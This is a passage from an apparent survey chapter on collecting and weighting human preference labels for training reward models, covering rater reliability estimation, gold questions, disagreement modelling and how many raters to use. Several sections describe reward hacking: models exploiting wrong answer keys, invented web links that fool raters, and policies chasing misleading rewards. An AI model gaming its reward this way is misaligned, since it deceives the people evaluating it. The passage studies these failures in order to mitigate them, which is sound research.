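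Consistent errors in an answer key can have a similar effect. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model on problems whose supposedly correct answers were all wrong. The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so it could earn reward by repeating its own mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher than when it was trained on correct answers, but its accuracy was 8–10% lower. Earlier studies had reported that models could learn almost as well from wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in the dataset they checked were right.

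Human errors in answer keys also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 problems that asked for a database query and corrected the answers to 372 of them. Models trained on the original answers were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. These errors didn't come from differences between raters, but they show that a fixed and exact standard can still reward wrong answers.

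Inconsistent labels do not always lead to gaming either. In AlpacaFarm, labels from 13 varied raters led to over-optimisation only after the researchers flipped some of them at random, and flipping 17.5% was not enough. Gaming also depends on the amount of data and the strength of the optimisation. A noise rate that would be harmless in a large dataset can leave exploitable errors in a small one, and a developer who stops training early may never reach the point where quality falls.

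Some disagreement makes gaming harder. If 95% of raters are fooled by an invented link, an answer that contains one scores 2.9 points higher than an equally good answer without it. If only 60% are fooled, and the other 40% open the link and reject the answer, the gap falls to 0.4. Once most raters open the link, inventing one lowers the reward. A developer who dismissed the dissenting 5% in the first group to improve agreement would lose the only raters who had checked the link.

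## Estimating how reliable each rater is

In that example, the few raters who open the invented link are the ones to trust, but a developer who has pooled the labels can't identify them. A developer who records who gave each label can compare raters over many items and give more weight to those who judge well. However, the developer usually has no correct labels to score them against.

### Accuracy without an answer key

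*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote on each item, and estimates each rater's accuracy by how often they match that guess. It then uses these accuracies to update how likely each label is to be true, which gives a better guess and new accuracies. The two steps alternate until the estimates barely change.

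Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, while two raters who are right 60% of the time prefer B. If neither answer was more likely to be better beforehand and the raters make independent mistakes, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4.$$

A therefore has an 80% chance of being the better answer, even though it lost the vote. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the stronger one.

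The accuracies can be worked out from how often the raters agree with one another. If raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and agree on a share $a_{12}$ of items, then

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

Of the three raters above, the stronger one would agree with each of the others on 58% of items, and the two weaker ones would agree with each other on 52%. These rates give $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $p_1$ is 0.9. The stronger rater is identifiable because they agree with each colleague more often than the colleagues agree with each other.

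Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that raters are right more often than not. It also needs at least three raters, because two people who agree on 58% of items could be right 90% and 60% of the time, or 70% each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two raters, both AI classifiers of code comments, and its researchers started the procedure from 400 human-labelled items.

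Dawid and Skene's full model gives each rater a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy. The matrix is a table of how likely the rater is to give each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. It can capture habits such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. But it requires estimating 6 separate numbers per rater with three possible labels and 20 with five, according to the formula in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013). With few labels per rater, the estimates can reflect chance patterns rather than habits. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this overfitting and proposes related models to reduce it.

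### Reliability in the Bradley–Terry model

A developer can build the same idea into a reward model by giving each rater $i$ a reliability $\beta_i$, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then estimates the rewards and the $\beta$ values together. This requires an identifier for each rater and enough overlap in what the raters judge. If one person judges only recipes and another only contracts, a low $\beta$ could mean a careless rater or a set of closely matched answers. Doubling every $\beta$ and halving every reward gap leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer also has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average $\beta$ to 1.

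Estimating a rater's reliability precisely also takes many labels from that rater. If a rater is right 70% of the time, their estimated accuracy has a standard error of about 14 percentage points after 10 labels and 3 points after 200, even when the correct answers are known. MultiPref has roughly 200 labels per person on average.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate raters' relative reliability from repeated choices on one pair of answers. If a rater with reliability $\beta$ chooses the better answer with probability $p$, then $\beta$ times the reward gap equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This product is 2.20 for a rater who chooses the better answer 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who does so 60% of the time. The reward gap is the same for both, so the first rater's $\beta$ is 5.4 times larger.

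They tested this on two simulated raters with $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 1, and considered a mean squared error of 0.061 accurate. That is a typical error of about 0.25, small enough to tell a good rater from a nearly random one but too large to rank similar raters. Real people would also remember their earlier answers, so repeating a question would not give independent choices.

### Choosing whom to ask

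A developer can use estimates of reliability to decide who should judge the next pair. In the expertise benchmark described earlier, the algorithm asked the rater with the highest $\beta$. Freedman and colleagues' method, active teacher selection, also considers what each answer would cost and whether asking is worthwhile.

They tested it on a program that recommends AI conferences to a student. At each of 1,000 steps, the program either recommends a conference and earns a reward it can't observe, or asks one of three simulated professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. It tracks which rewards are still plausible, simulates several steps ahead and takes the action with the best expected result.

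Across 20 versions of the task, active selection earned more than programs that gathered information for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. A program that could decide when to ask but was given a random professor typically failed to identify the best conference.

The professors had $\beta$ values of 0, 0.01 and 50, which made these advantages larger than they would be with ordinary raters. A professor with $\beta = 0.01$ picks the more relevant of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time, even when the two differ in relevance by 7 points, so two of the three professors gave almost no useful information. The programs with a fixed schedule had to rely on the professor with $\beta = 0.01$.

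A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. A rater with $\beta = 50$ picks the better answer almost every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 5. A rater with $\beta = 0.4$ picks it 60% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 88% of the time when it is 5, so how often this rater makes mistakes shows how large the gap is. This matters when a developer has to weigh a small improvement in one quality against a large loss in another.

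A second simulation replaced the professors with COVID-19 tests that differed in price and accuracy. Only active selection both found the best vaccine and kept testing costs low. A program that never paid for a test earned slightly more reward but didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

Neither simulation involved human raters or a language model. The method works with a small table of possible rewards, and no such table could cover every answer a chatbot might give. Freedman and colleagues suggest approximations for neural networks but leave them to later work.

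### Weighting pairs by reliable agreement

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's procedure to real people's preference labels. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), estimates each rater's confusion matrix and infers whether A is better, B is better or the answers are tied. It leaves out the inferred ties and gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. If one answer gets a share $P$ of the votes after weighting by reliability, then

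$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one vote 0.64 and a three-to-two vote 0.51, so even the most contested pairs count for more than half as much as unanimous ones. When the researchers used $s$ itself as the weight, which nearly ignores a three-to-two vote, the method did no better than ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). This may be partly because the smaller weights weakened training overall.

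The researchers trained two openly available language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. The table shows how often the trained models beat a version of GPT-4 on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Data and method | Llama, equal votes | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, equal votes | Qwen, RGPO |
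|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 30.3% | – | 49.1% | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO improved every figure in the table. Counting two further measures, it improved 32 of 36 results, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. Some of the largest gains came from training runs that had gone badly. By the measure in the table, all the Qwen models trained on HelpSteer2 did worse than the original model, with or without RGPO. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, those trained with DPO or IPO did somewhat better than the original.

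The HelpSteer2 results also cast doubt on the idea that the gains come from knowing which people are reliable. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone whose label came first in a pair's list as one rater, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. Each of the resulting six "raters" stood for many people. They found that scoring patterns differed between these positions, which may be useful to know but doesn't show how reliable any individual is.

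Another possible explanation is that RGPO removes more of the contested pairs. It classed 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, while a simple vote classed about 12% of each as ties. The researchers did show that dropping pairs that MultiPref's raters had reported low confidence in helped less than RGPO. A stricter check would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes, without estimating anyone's reliability.

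The reliability scores averaged 0.65 in MultiPref, and most of those below 0.4 belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. A company that dismissed raters for low scores might therefore dismiss mainly newcomers.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* points out that Dawid and Skene's model has no term for difficulty, although Huang and colleagues say that the scores allow for the difficulty of each person's work. When A and B are equally likely to be better under the model, a rater earns half a point for choosing either, so someone who gets many such pairs will look less accurate than a colleague who gets easy ones.

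### Raters who use the scale differently

Some differences between raters are harmless once the developer knows about them. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give a decent answer 60 and another 85, although both think equally well of it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

$$\text{score}_i = a_i\, r + b_i + \text{noise}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $b_i$ is how generous rater $i$ is and $a_i$ is how much of the scale they use.

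A person who has scored only a few answers may look generous by chance, so PEBS moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The estimate keeps a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$ of its distance from the average, where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between raters and $V$ is the variance due to chance. Suppose someone's scores seem 20 points too generous, raters typically differ from the average by 10 points, and a single score typically varies by 23 points due to chance. PEBS would estimate that the person is about 11 points too generous after six scores, and about 18 points after 60.

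Raj tested PEBS on scores that 1,394 real people gave in PRISM. Using one line for everybody to predict new scores gave a typical error of 25.5 points. PEBS reduced this error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points, while a separate line for each person, without the adjustment towards the average, reduced it by 7.0%. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%.

Correcting only for raters' generosity accounted for 7.5 of the 8.6 points of improvement on PRISM. This correction helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so most of the gain came from learning which raters score high or low. The correction did not change the reward model's 68.3% accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person prefers, because a generous rater adds about the same number of points to both.

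The size of the scores still matters in policy training. In a reinforcement learning test on PRISM, the policy trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed as it moved away from the starting model, while the policy trained on corrected rewards did not. This suggests that inconsistent use of a scale can contribute to over-optimisation, but the evidence comes from a single test.

PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and it needed at least five scores per person to do better than using one line for everyone. On MultiPref, where people choose between answers instead of scoring them, it reduced the error by only 0.5%. For two of four other language models, PEBS made errors far larger when they predicted how coherent answers were. Raj also warns that PEBS moves the estimates for people with few scores furthest towards the average, which could hide the views of underrepresented groups if their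 members rate less often.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong but not who gave them, it can correct the training loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* describes a method of this kind called robust DPO. If each label has a chance $e$ of being flipped, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{label}) - e\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e},$$

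where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. It has the same effect as correcting the share of votes. In the earlier example, flipping a quarter of the labels reduced a 90% preference to 70%, and the correction recovers it: $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.5 = 0.90$.

The developer rarely knows the flip rate, and a wrong guess can do harm. If only 15% of labels were flipped, the observed share would be 78%, and correcting for 25% would turn it into an impossible 106%. Training would then keep widening the score gap without limit. The correction also can't distinguish mistakes from genuine differences in preference. If 30% of people really prefer the other answer, correcting for a 25% flip rate lowers that share to 10%.

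*On Symmetric Losses* proposes a loss that doesn't require a known flip rate. With a symmetric loss, the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to the same total, for example 1. Flipping labels at random with probability $e$ then turns a true loss of $\ell$ into an average of $e + (1-2e)\ell$, so whichever reward model does best on the flipped labels also does best on the true ones. However, the reward model learns only which response the majority prefers, so with enough training, a 51% preference would produce as large a score gap as a 99% preference. Both methods also assume that mistakes are equally common on all pairs, whereas raters make more of them on difficult ones.

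### Predicting disagreement

Another approach is to keep the disagreement and teach the reward model to predict it. *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models favor one answer as strongly when raters are divided as when they are unanimous. Its alternative gives each answer a mean reward and a variance, and the variance represents how much people differ about the answer. A reward difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and a difference above 1.5 counts as a significant preference.

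The model can then make very different predictions for two pairs with the same average difference. Suppose the difference averages zero in both pairs, but its standard deviation is 0.4 in the first and 2 in the second. The model would predict that 79% of people call the first pair a tie. For the second, it would predict only 20% ties, with 23% of people significantly preferring A and another 23% significantly preferring B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a score gap of zero.

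The researchers trained this model on real raters' labels and tested how well it could identify pairs on which people significantly preferred opposite answers. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a divided pair as more divisive than a pair on which people agree. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.46 with an ordinary reward model to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts how many people will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, also a gain of about 0.16. Accuracy at predicting individual preferences hardly changed.

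Random guessing would score 0.5, so these models still miss many divided pairs. But they need several labels per pair only during training, and can then flag pairs that nobody has rated. The researchers used one of these models to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a set of real user requests. Of the top 50, 21 involved disagreement over whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and 8 could reasonably be interpreted in more than one way.

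A developer could send flagged pairs to more raters or give raters a clearer rule. Dropping the pairs would remove much of the evidence about refusals and ambiguous requests, where people most need the chatbot to behave predictably.

### Lower rewards where raters disagree

The reward can also be reduced during policy training when people disagree, so that the policy has less to gain from disputed behaviour. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value $\mu$ of an action by a number that grows with uncertainty:

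$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among several copies of the learning program, $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among raters, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. An action with a value of 8 and a divisor of 4 scores 2, so it ranks below an undisputed action with a value of 3.

Singha used three simulated raters. In one experiment, a program moved around a 10-by-10 grid that contained a goal and three traps, which gave a misleading reward. The discount reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The recorded reward fell from 166 to 1.2. This fall is a good sign because most of the earlier reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so the program may have avoided the traps partly by achieving very little. Another comparison in the paper lists only 10 visits for the same method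 and grid size, which makes the exact reduction hard to trust.

Dividing a Bradley–Terry reward by uncertainty would work poorly, because only the gaps between scores have meaning. Suppose a disputed answer scores 2 and an undisputed one scores 1.5. Halving the disputed answer's score to 1 puts it below the undisputed answer. Subtracting 10 from both original scores changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry model, but halving the disputed answer's score now raises it from −8 to −4, which keeps it above the undisputed answer's −8.5. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would avoid this problem.

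The method also relies on the assumption that rewards are less accurate where raters disagree. This assumption fails when every rater likes an invented link that none of them opens. If one rater starts opening the links, the disagreement lowers the reward, as the developer wants. But an honest answer to a controversial question would also lose reward because raters disagree about it, and the policy might learn to give bland answers that nobody objects to.

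### When the majority is wrong

The main objection to these reliability estimates is that they measure agreement, and a rater can agree with the majority and still be wrong. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is known (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplified version of reality that has still proved very useful. The independence assumption fails when the same confident wording misleads raters who lack expertise.

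In the earlier example, an expert is right 90% of the time and two other raters are each right 60% of the time. If the two weaker raters both favour long answers, they might agree with each other on 80% of pairs instead of 52%. The same calculation would then estimate the expert's accuracy at 60% and each of the others' at 89%. When the expert disagrees with both, the model would assign a probability of about 98% to the expert being wrong, although the expert is actually right in 84% of these cases. More labels would only narrow the uncertainty around these wrong estimates.

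Raters whose values differ from the majority's can lose their influence in the same way. Suppose half the pairs have an obviously better answer and the other half differ only in length, and that 80% of raters prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones. If the model treats the majority's choice as correct, the raters who prefer long answers appear to be right half the time, which is no better than chance. The version with one accuracy per rater then gives their votes no weight, even on the pairs with an obviously better answer.

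This concern is realistic because *Diverging Preferences* attributes most disagreement in the two datasets used to test RGPO to taste or unclear prompts. Huang and colleagues reply that the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary of conflicting labels and need not be the one correct answer. That describes the mathematics fairly, but the training still treats people whose labels differ from the summary as less reliable. In a plain-language account of the method, Huang and colleagues say it lets the model focus on examples where people strongly agree. That aim is reasonable for obvious mistakes but questionable for contested advice.

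Gold questions, which have known answers, can solve the first problem. In the example above, 20 of them would usually be enough to show that the expert is more accurate than the other two. Gold questions work only where a correct answer exists, so they can test knowledge of drug doses but not judgements of warmth or tact. Estimating a separate reliability for each subject would also help, because expertise varies by subject. But a person with 200 labels spread over ten subjects has only about 20 in each.

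For differences in values, a better reply is to stop assuming that all raters share one reward. Some extensions of Dawid and Skene's model, which *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reviews, sort people into groups with similar patterns of error. These still assume one true label per item, so they can describe a minority's habits but not treat its preferences as equally valid. That requires a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$:

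$$P_i(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r_{g(i)}(A) - r_{g(i)}(B)]\big).$$

The people who prefer long answers could then have a high $\beta$ within their own group instead of a low one among all raters. However, a group that makes up 5% of 200 raters has only ten members. At 200 labels each, they would provide 2,000 labels, while developers usually train reward models on tens of thousands. Freedman and colleagues warn that if the reliability estimates are biased, a system that uses them to choose whom to ask may rarely consult some groups. They recommend checking the estimates for demographic bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

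Sorting raters into groups also doesn't show why they disagree. In the painkiller example, the pharmacists who choose the correct dose would form one group. If the same share of raters knew nothing about doses but liked cautious answers, they could label that pair the same way and form the same group. The developer would need to find out what the group's members know, or ask for their reasons, before deciding whether to follow them on medical questions or treat their choices as a matter of taste.

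## Collecting more consistent ratings

Besides using reliability estimates to reweight existing labels, a developer can change how it collects new ones, for example by testing raters before hiring them, checking their work or asking them a narrower question. These measures often raise agreement between raters, but whether they improve the reward depends on which disagreements they remove.

### Screening raters before they start

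A developer screens raters by asking candidates to judge pairs that its own staff have already labelled, then hiring those who agree with the staff most often. OpenAI used a flexible cutoff of 75% for InstructGPT, and the 16 crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm had also passed a test. Screening costs little, but with short tests, weak candidates often pass and strong ones often fail. On a test with 25 comparisons and a pass mark of 19, someone who would agree with the staff 80% of the time in the long run has a 22% chance of failing, and someone who would agree 70% of the time has a 34% chance of passing.

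A longer test would produce fewer errors, but it would still measure taste as well as care. Suppose half the pairs have a clearly better answer, while the other half differ mainly in length and the staff always chose the longer answer. A careful candidate who likes short answers might get 95% of the clear pairs right but match none of the others, and score about 48%. A candidate who always picks the longer answer without reading would match about half of the clear pairs and all of the others, and pass with 75%. On the clear pairs alone, the careful candidate would score 95% and the other about 50%.

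Screening did not visibly raise agreement among OpenAI's raters. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another only 66% of the time, even though they had all passed a screening test.

### Gold questions

A developer can keep testing raters after hiring them by mixing gold questions into their work. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good gold question looks like an ordinary item and has an answer that is certain. If careful people are evenly split on a pair, the developer can't tell from a rater's choice whether the rater made an effort. If gold questions are easy to recognise, raters can answer them carefully and skim the rest.

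To find suitable pairs cheaply, the researchers predicted people's preferences with a trained reward model and kept the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the most confident 10% of predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time.

In the 90-person experiment mentioned earlier, each person chose which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For half the people, the gold questions looked like the other pairs. For the rest, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

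| Gold questions | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of raters who missed one or both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looked like other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs. The disguised questions separated the two groups by 11 points and the instructed ones by 7. The difference between those gaps is only about a third of a pair per person, with 45 people in each half of the experiment, so it is weak evidence that disguised questions work better. The experiment suggests that gold questions help identify careful raters. It doesn't show whether the bonus for answering them correctly made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered everyone the same bonus.

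Two gold questions are too few to judge an individual rater, because someone who guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a guesser would pass 0.6% of the time, while a rater who is right 95% of the time would almost always pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions or up to a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

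Choosing gold questions with a reward model could also carry the model's mistakes into the rater checks. If the model has learned to score answers with invented web links higher, it may assign a very high probability to such an answer being better. A rater who opened the link and rejected the answer would then fail the check. The researchers suggest that experts review the selected questions, which would help if the experts open the links too.

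### Asking the same question twice

Many preference items have no certain answer. For these, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some items twice and checking whether they make the same choice. In their guessing model, where a rater is careful on a share $\eta$ of items, suppose that even a careful rater changes their choice with probability $\delta/2$. The two labels then match with probability

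$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

If $\delta = 0.1$, a rater who is always careful matches their earlier label 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items matches it 86% of the time.

Expert checks would reveal much less than repeated items on contested pairs, so gold questions need clear answers. If careful raters and experts each choose the more popular answer 70% of the time, the fully careful rater agrees with an expert on 58% of pairs and the less careful rater on 56.4%. Telling these two raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take about 110 repeated items or roughly 10,000 expert checks. If careful raters and experts chose the more popular answer 95% of the time, the agreement rates would be 90.5% and 82.4%, and expert checks would work nearly as well as repeats.

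Real datasets contain a mixture of clear and contested pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that for three of the four datasets they examined, an employer would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, even if it knew exactly how opinion divided on each pair. They point out that an employer with enough experts to do this could have them label the data instead. Asking a rater who labels 1,000 items to repeat 110 of them adds only 11% to the rater's work.

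However, a careless rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent. Attentive raters can change their minds, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, and do so more on some subjects than others, so a low consistency score may mean that a rater received difficult items. The developer could allow for this by comparing raters on the same repeated items, but would still need gold questions to catch raters who follow a simple rule.

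### Paying for quality

The principal–agent models described earlier can also be used to compare ways of paying raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how far a company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe raters' effort directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, the slow rate given earlier, where $n$ is the number of checks. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and no other payment scheme has a faster rate. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall by 75% under steadily rising pay, compared with a little over half under the bonus.

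The amounts can be large, though. Suppose a rater gives 1,000 labels, 100 of which repeat earlier items, and careful work costs an extra $1 of time per label. Working carefully on all the items instead of 80% of them costs the rater another $200 and produces about nine more matches. The company must then pay more than $22 per match to make the extra care worthwhile. At that rate the rater would earn about $2,100 for 95 matches, so the company would have to reduce the basic pay or reward only matches above some threshold.

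These results assume that raters understand the payment scheme and are equally careful on every item. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that the company can control effort less precisely with steadily rising pay than with a bonus that has a fixed standard. The theory gives reasons to prefer some schemes over others, but it doesn't show how much they would improve real preference labels.

### How many people should rate each item

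Collecting more labels per item reduces random error and shows how opinion divides. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair. With five raters, at least four will choose the same answer 37.5% of the time, which looks like at least 80% support. With 15 raters, at least 12 will do so only 3.5% of the time.

A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined how many raters a reliable test of AI models needs. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers built a simulator based on five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse than the other by a known amount, and measured how reliably different numbers of items and raters revealed the difference. The usual three to five raters per item were often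 too few, and reliable results that captured the range of opinion generally needed more than ten.

The best number of raters per item depended on the purpose of the test. It was better to use many items with a few raters each when checking whether a model matches the majority's verdict, and fewer items with many raters each when comparing the whole spread of opinion. About 1,000 ratings could be enough with the right balance, while a much larger number could give unreliable results with the wrong one.

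Other research on evaluation also finds a tradeoff between collecting more ratings per item and rating more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, up to 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. The second study compared only one and two ratings per document, too few to measure the spread of opinion, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

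Raters also carry their habits from one item to the next, so their ratings are less informative than if each came from a new person. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings.

A developer can set the number from a small pilot instead of using a general rule. If $\rho_1$ is the correlation between two people's scores for the same items, the reliability of an average of $k$ scores is

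$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}.$$

To reach a reliability of 0.75, a developer needs five raters when $\rho_1 = 0.39$ and 12 when it is 0.2. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, used this method with cautious estimates of $\rho_1$ and calculated that it needed 12 raters for creativity and 8 for whether people could recognise the subject. But shared mistakes raise $\rho_1$, so the formula gives a lower number of raters when the same trick fools all of them. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) also warns that a larger panel is not guaranteed to be more reliable.

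These studies all concern evaluation, so their numbers don't carry over directly to training. A test has to measure each model's performance precisely, while a reward model can learn from one label on each of many similar pairs. A developer might collect one label on most training pairs and ten or more on a sample, which would show where people disagree without multiplying the budget by ten.

### Disputed and difficult items

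When several people rate the same item and disagree, the developer has to decide what to do. In an opinion piece for Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline.

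Tallam recommends finding the cause of a disagreement before choosing a label. If a reviewer overlooked a date, the developer can correct the label. If the guidelines didn't cover deadlines, the developer should change them and recheck earlier work. If the question lacked necessary information, the chatbot should ask for it. Some disputes are about priorities, such as whether a customer service bot should offer a refund at once or try to fix the problem first. Tallam argues that the organisation should settle these rather than leave them to a majority vote among contractors.

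Discussion takes several people's time, and raters can end up agreeing simply because one of them is more senior or confident. The developer can reduce this risk by recording each rater's label and reasons before they talk. Research papers give little guidance on how well such discussions work. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts, which found that fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

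Another option is to send difficult items to experts. If an ordinary label costs 50 cents and an expert's costs $5, giving experts 10% of the items raises the average cost from 50 to 95 cents. Simulations by Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that matching raters to questions can help a great deal, but they assumed perfect knowledge of each rater's expertise.

A developer that uses disagreement among raters to decide which items are difficult will miss some of the worst errors. If every ordinary rater chooses a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of painkiller, the item won't be flagged as difficult and no pharmacist will see it. Sending all medication questions to pharmacists would catch the mistake. The pharmacists could check the dose, while ordinary users judge whether the instructions are easy to follow.

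### Narrower questions

When raters give a single overall preference, each weighs accuracy, safety, tone and length in their own way. With a rubric, a list of criteria, they score each criterion separately and the developer decides how much each one counts. Suppose answer A scores 2 points higher for accuracy and answer B scores 3 points higher for warmth. If accuracy counts twice as much as warmth, A wins by 1 point, but if they count equally, B wins by 1. Raters who agree on every score can therefore still prefer different answers overall, and collecting separate scores removes this source of disagreement.

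In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Separate judgments require more questions per answer and increase the risk that the questions leave something out. In Tallam's example, if a rubric covered only the accuracy of the eligibility rules, both reviewers would agree that the answer was good.

Raters often disagree even when the questions are narrow. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Each person rated five answers, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On each quality, raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers. This measure counts even a one-point difference, and three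 people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time. Still, the result shows that many differences remain after a developer separates and defines the criteria.

The separate scores also showed combinations that an overall preference would hide. Of the answers people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic.

### Rating scales and training

Ali and colleagues then tested whether the scale and the treatment of disagreement affected trained models. They used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' outputs. With the full five-point ratings, the toxicity score fell by 0.242 from its level before this training. It fell by 0.225 with three points and by 0.198 with only "agree" and "disagree".

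The five-point scale therefore produced a 22% larger reduction than the two-point one. But every rater used the five-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter scales by merging its categories. For the two-point version, they also dropped all the neutral ratings. The experiment shows that discarding detail after collection can weaken training, but it didn't test how people would have answered if given only two options.

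The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---:|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. By comparison, models trained on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's.

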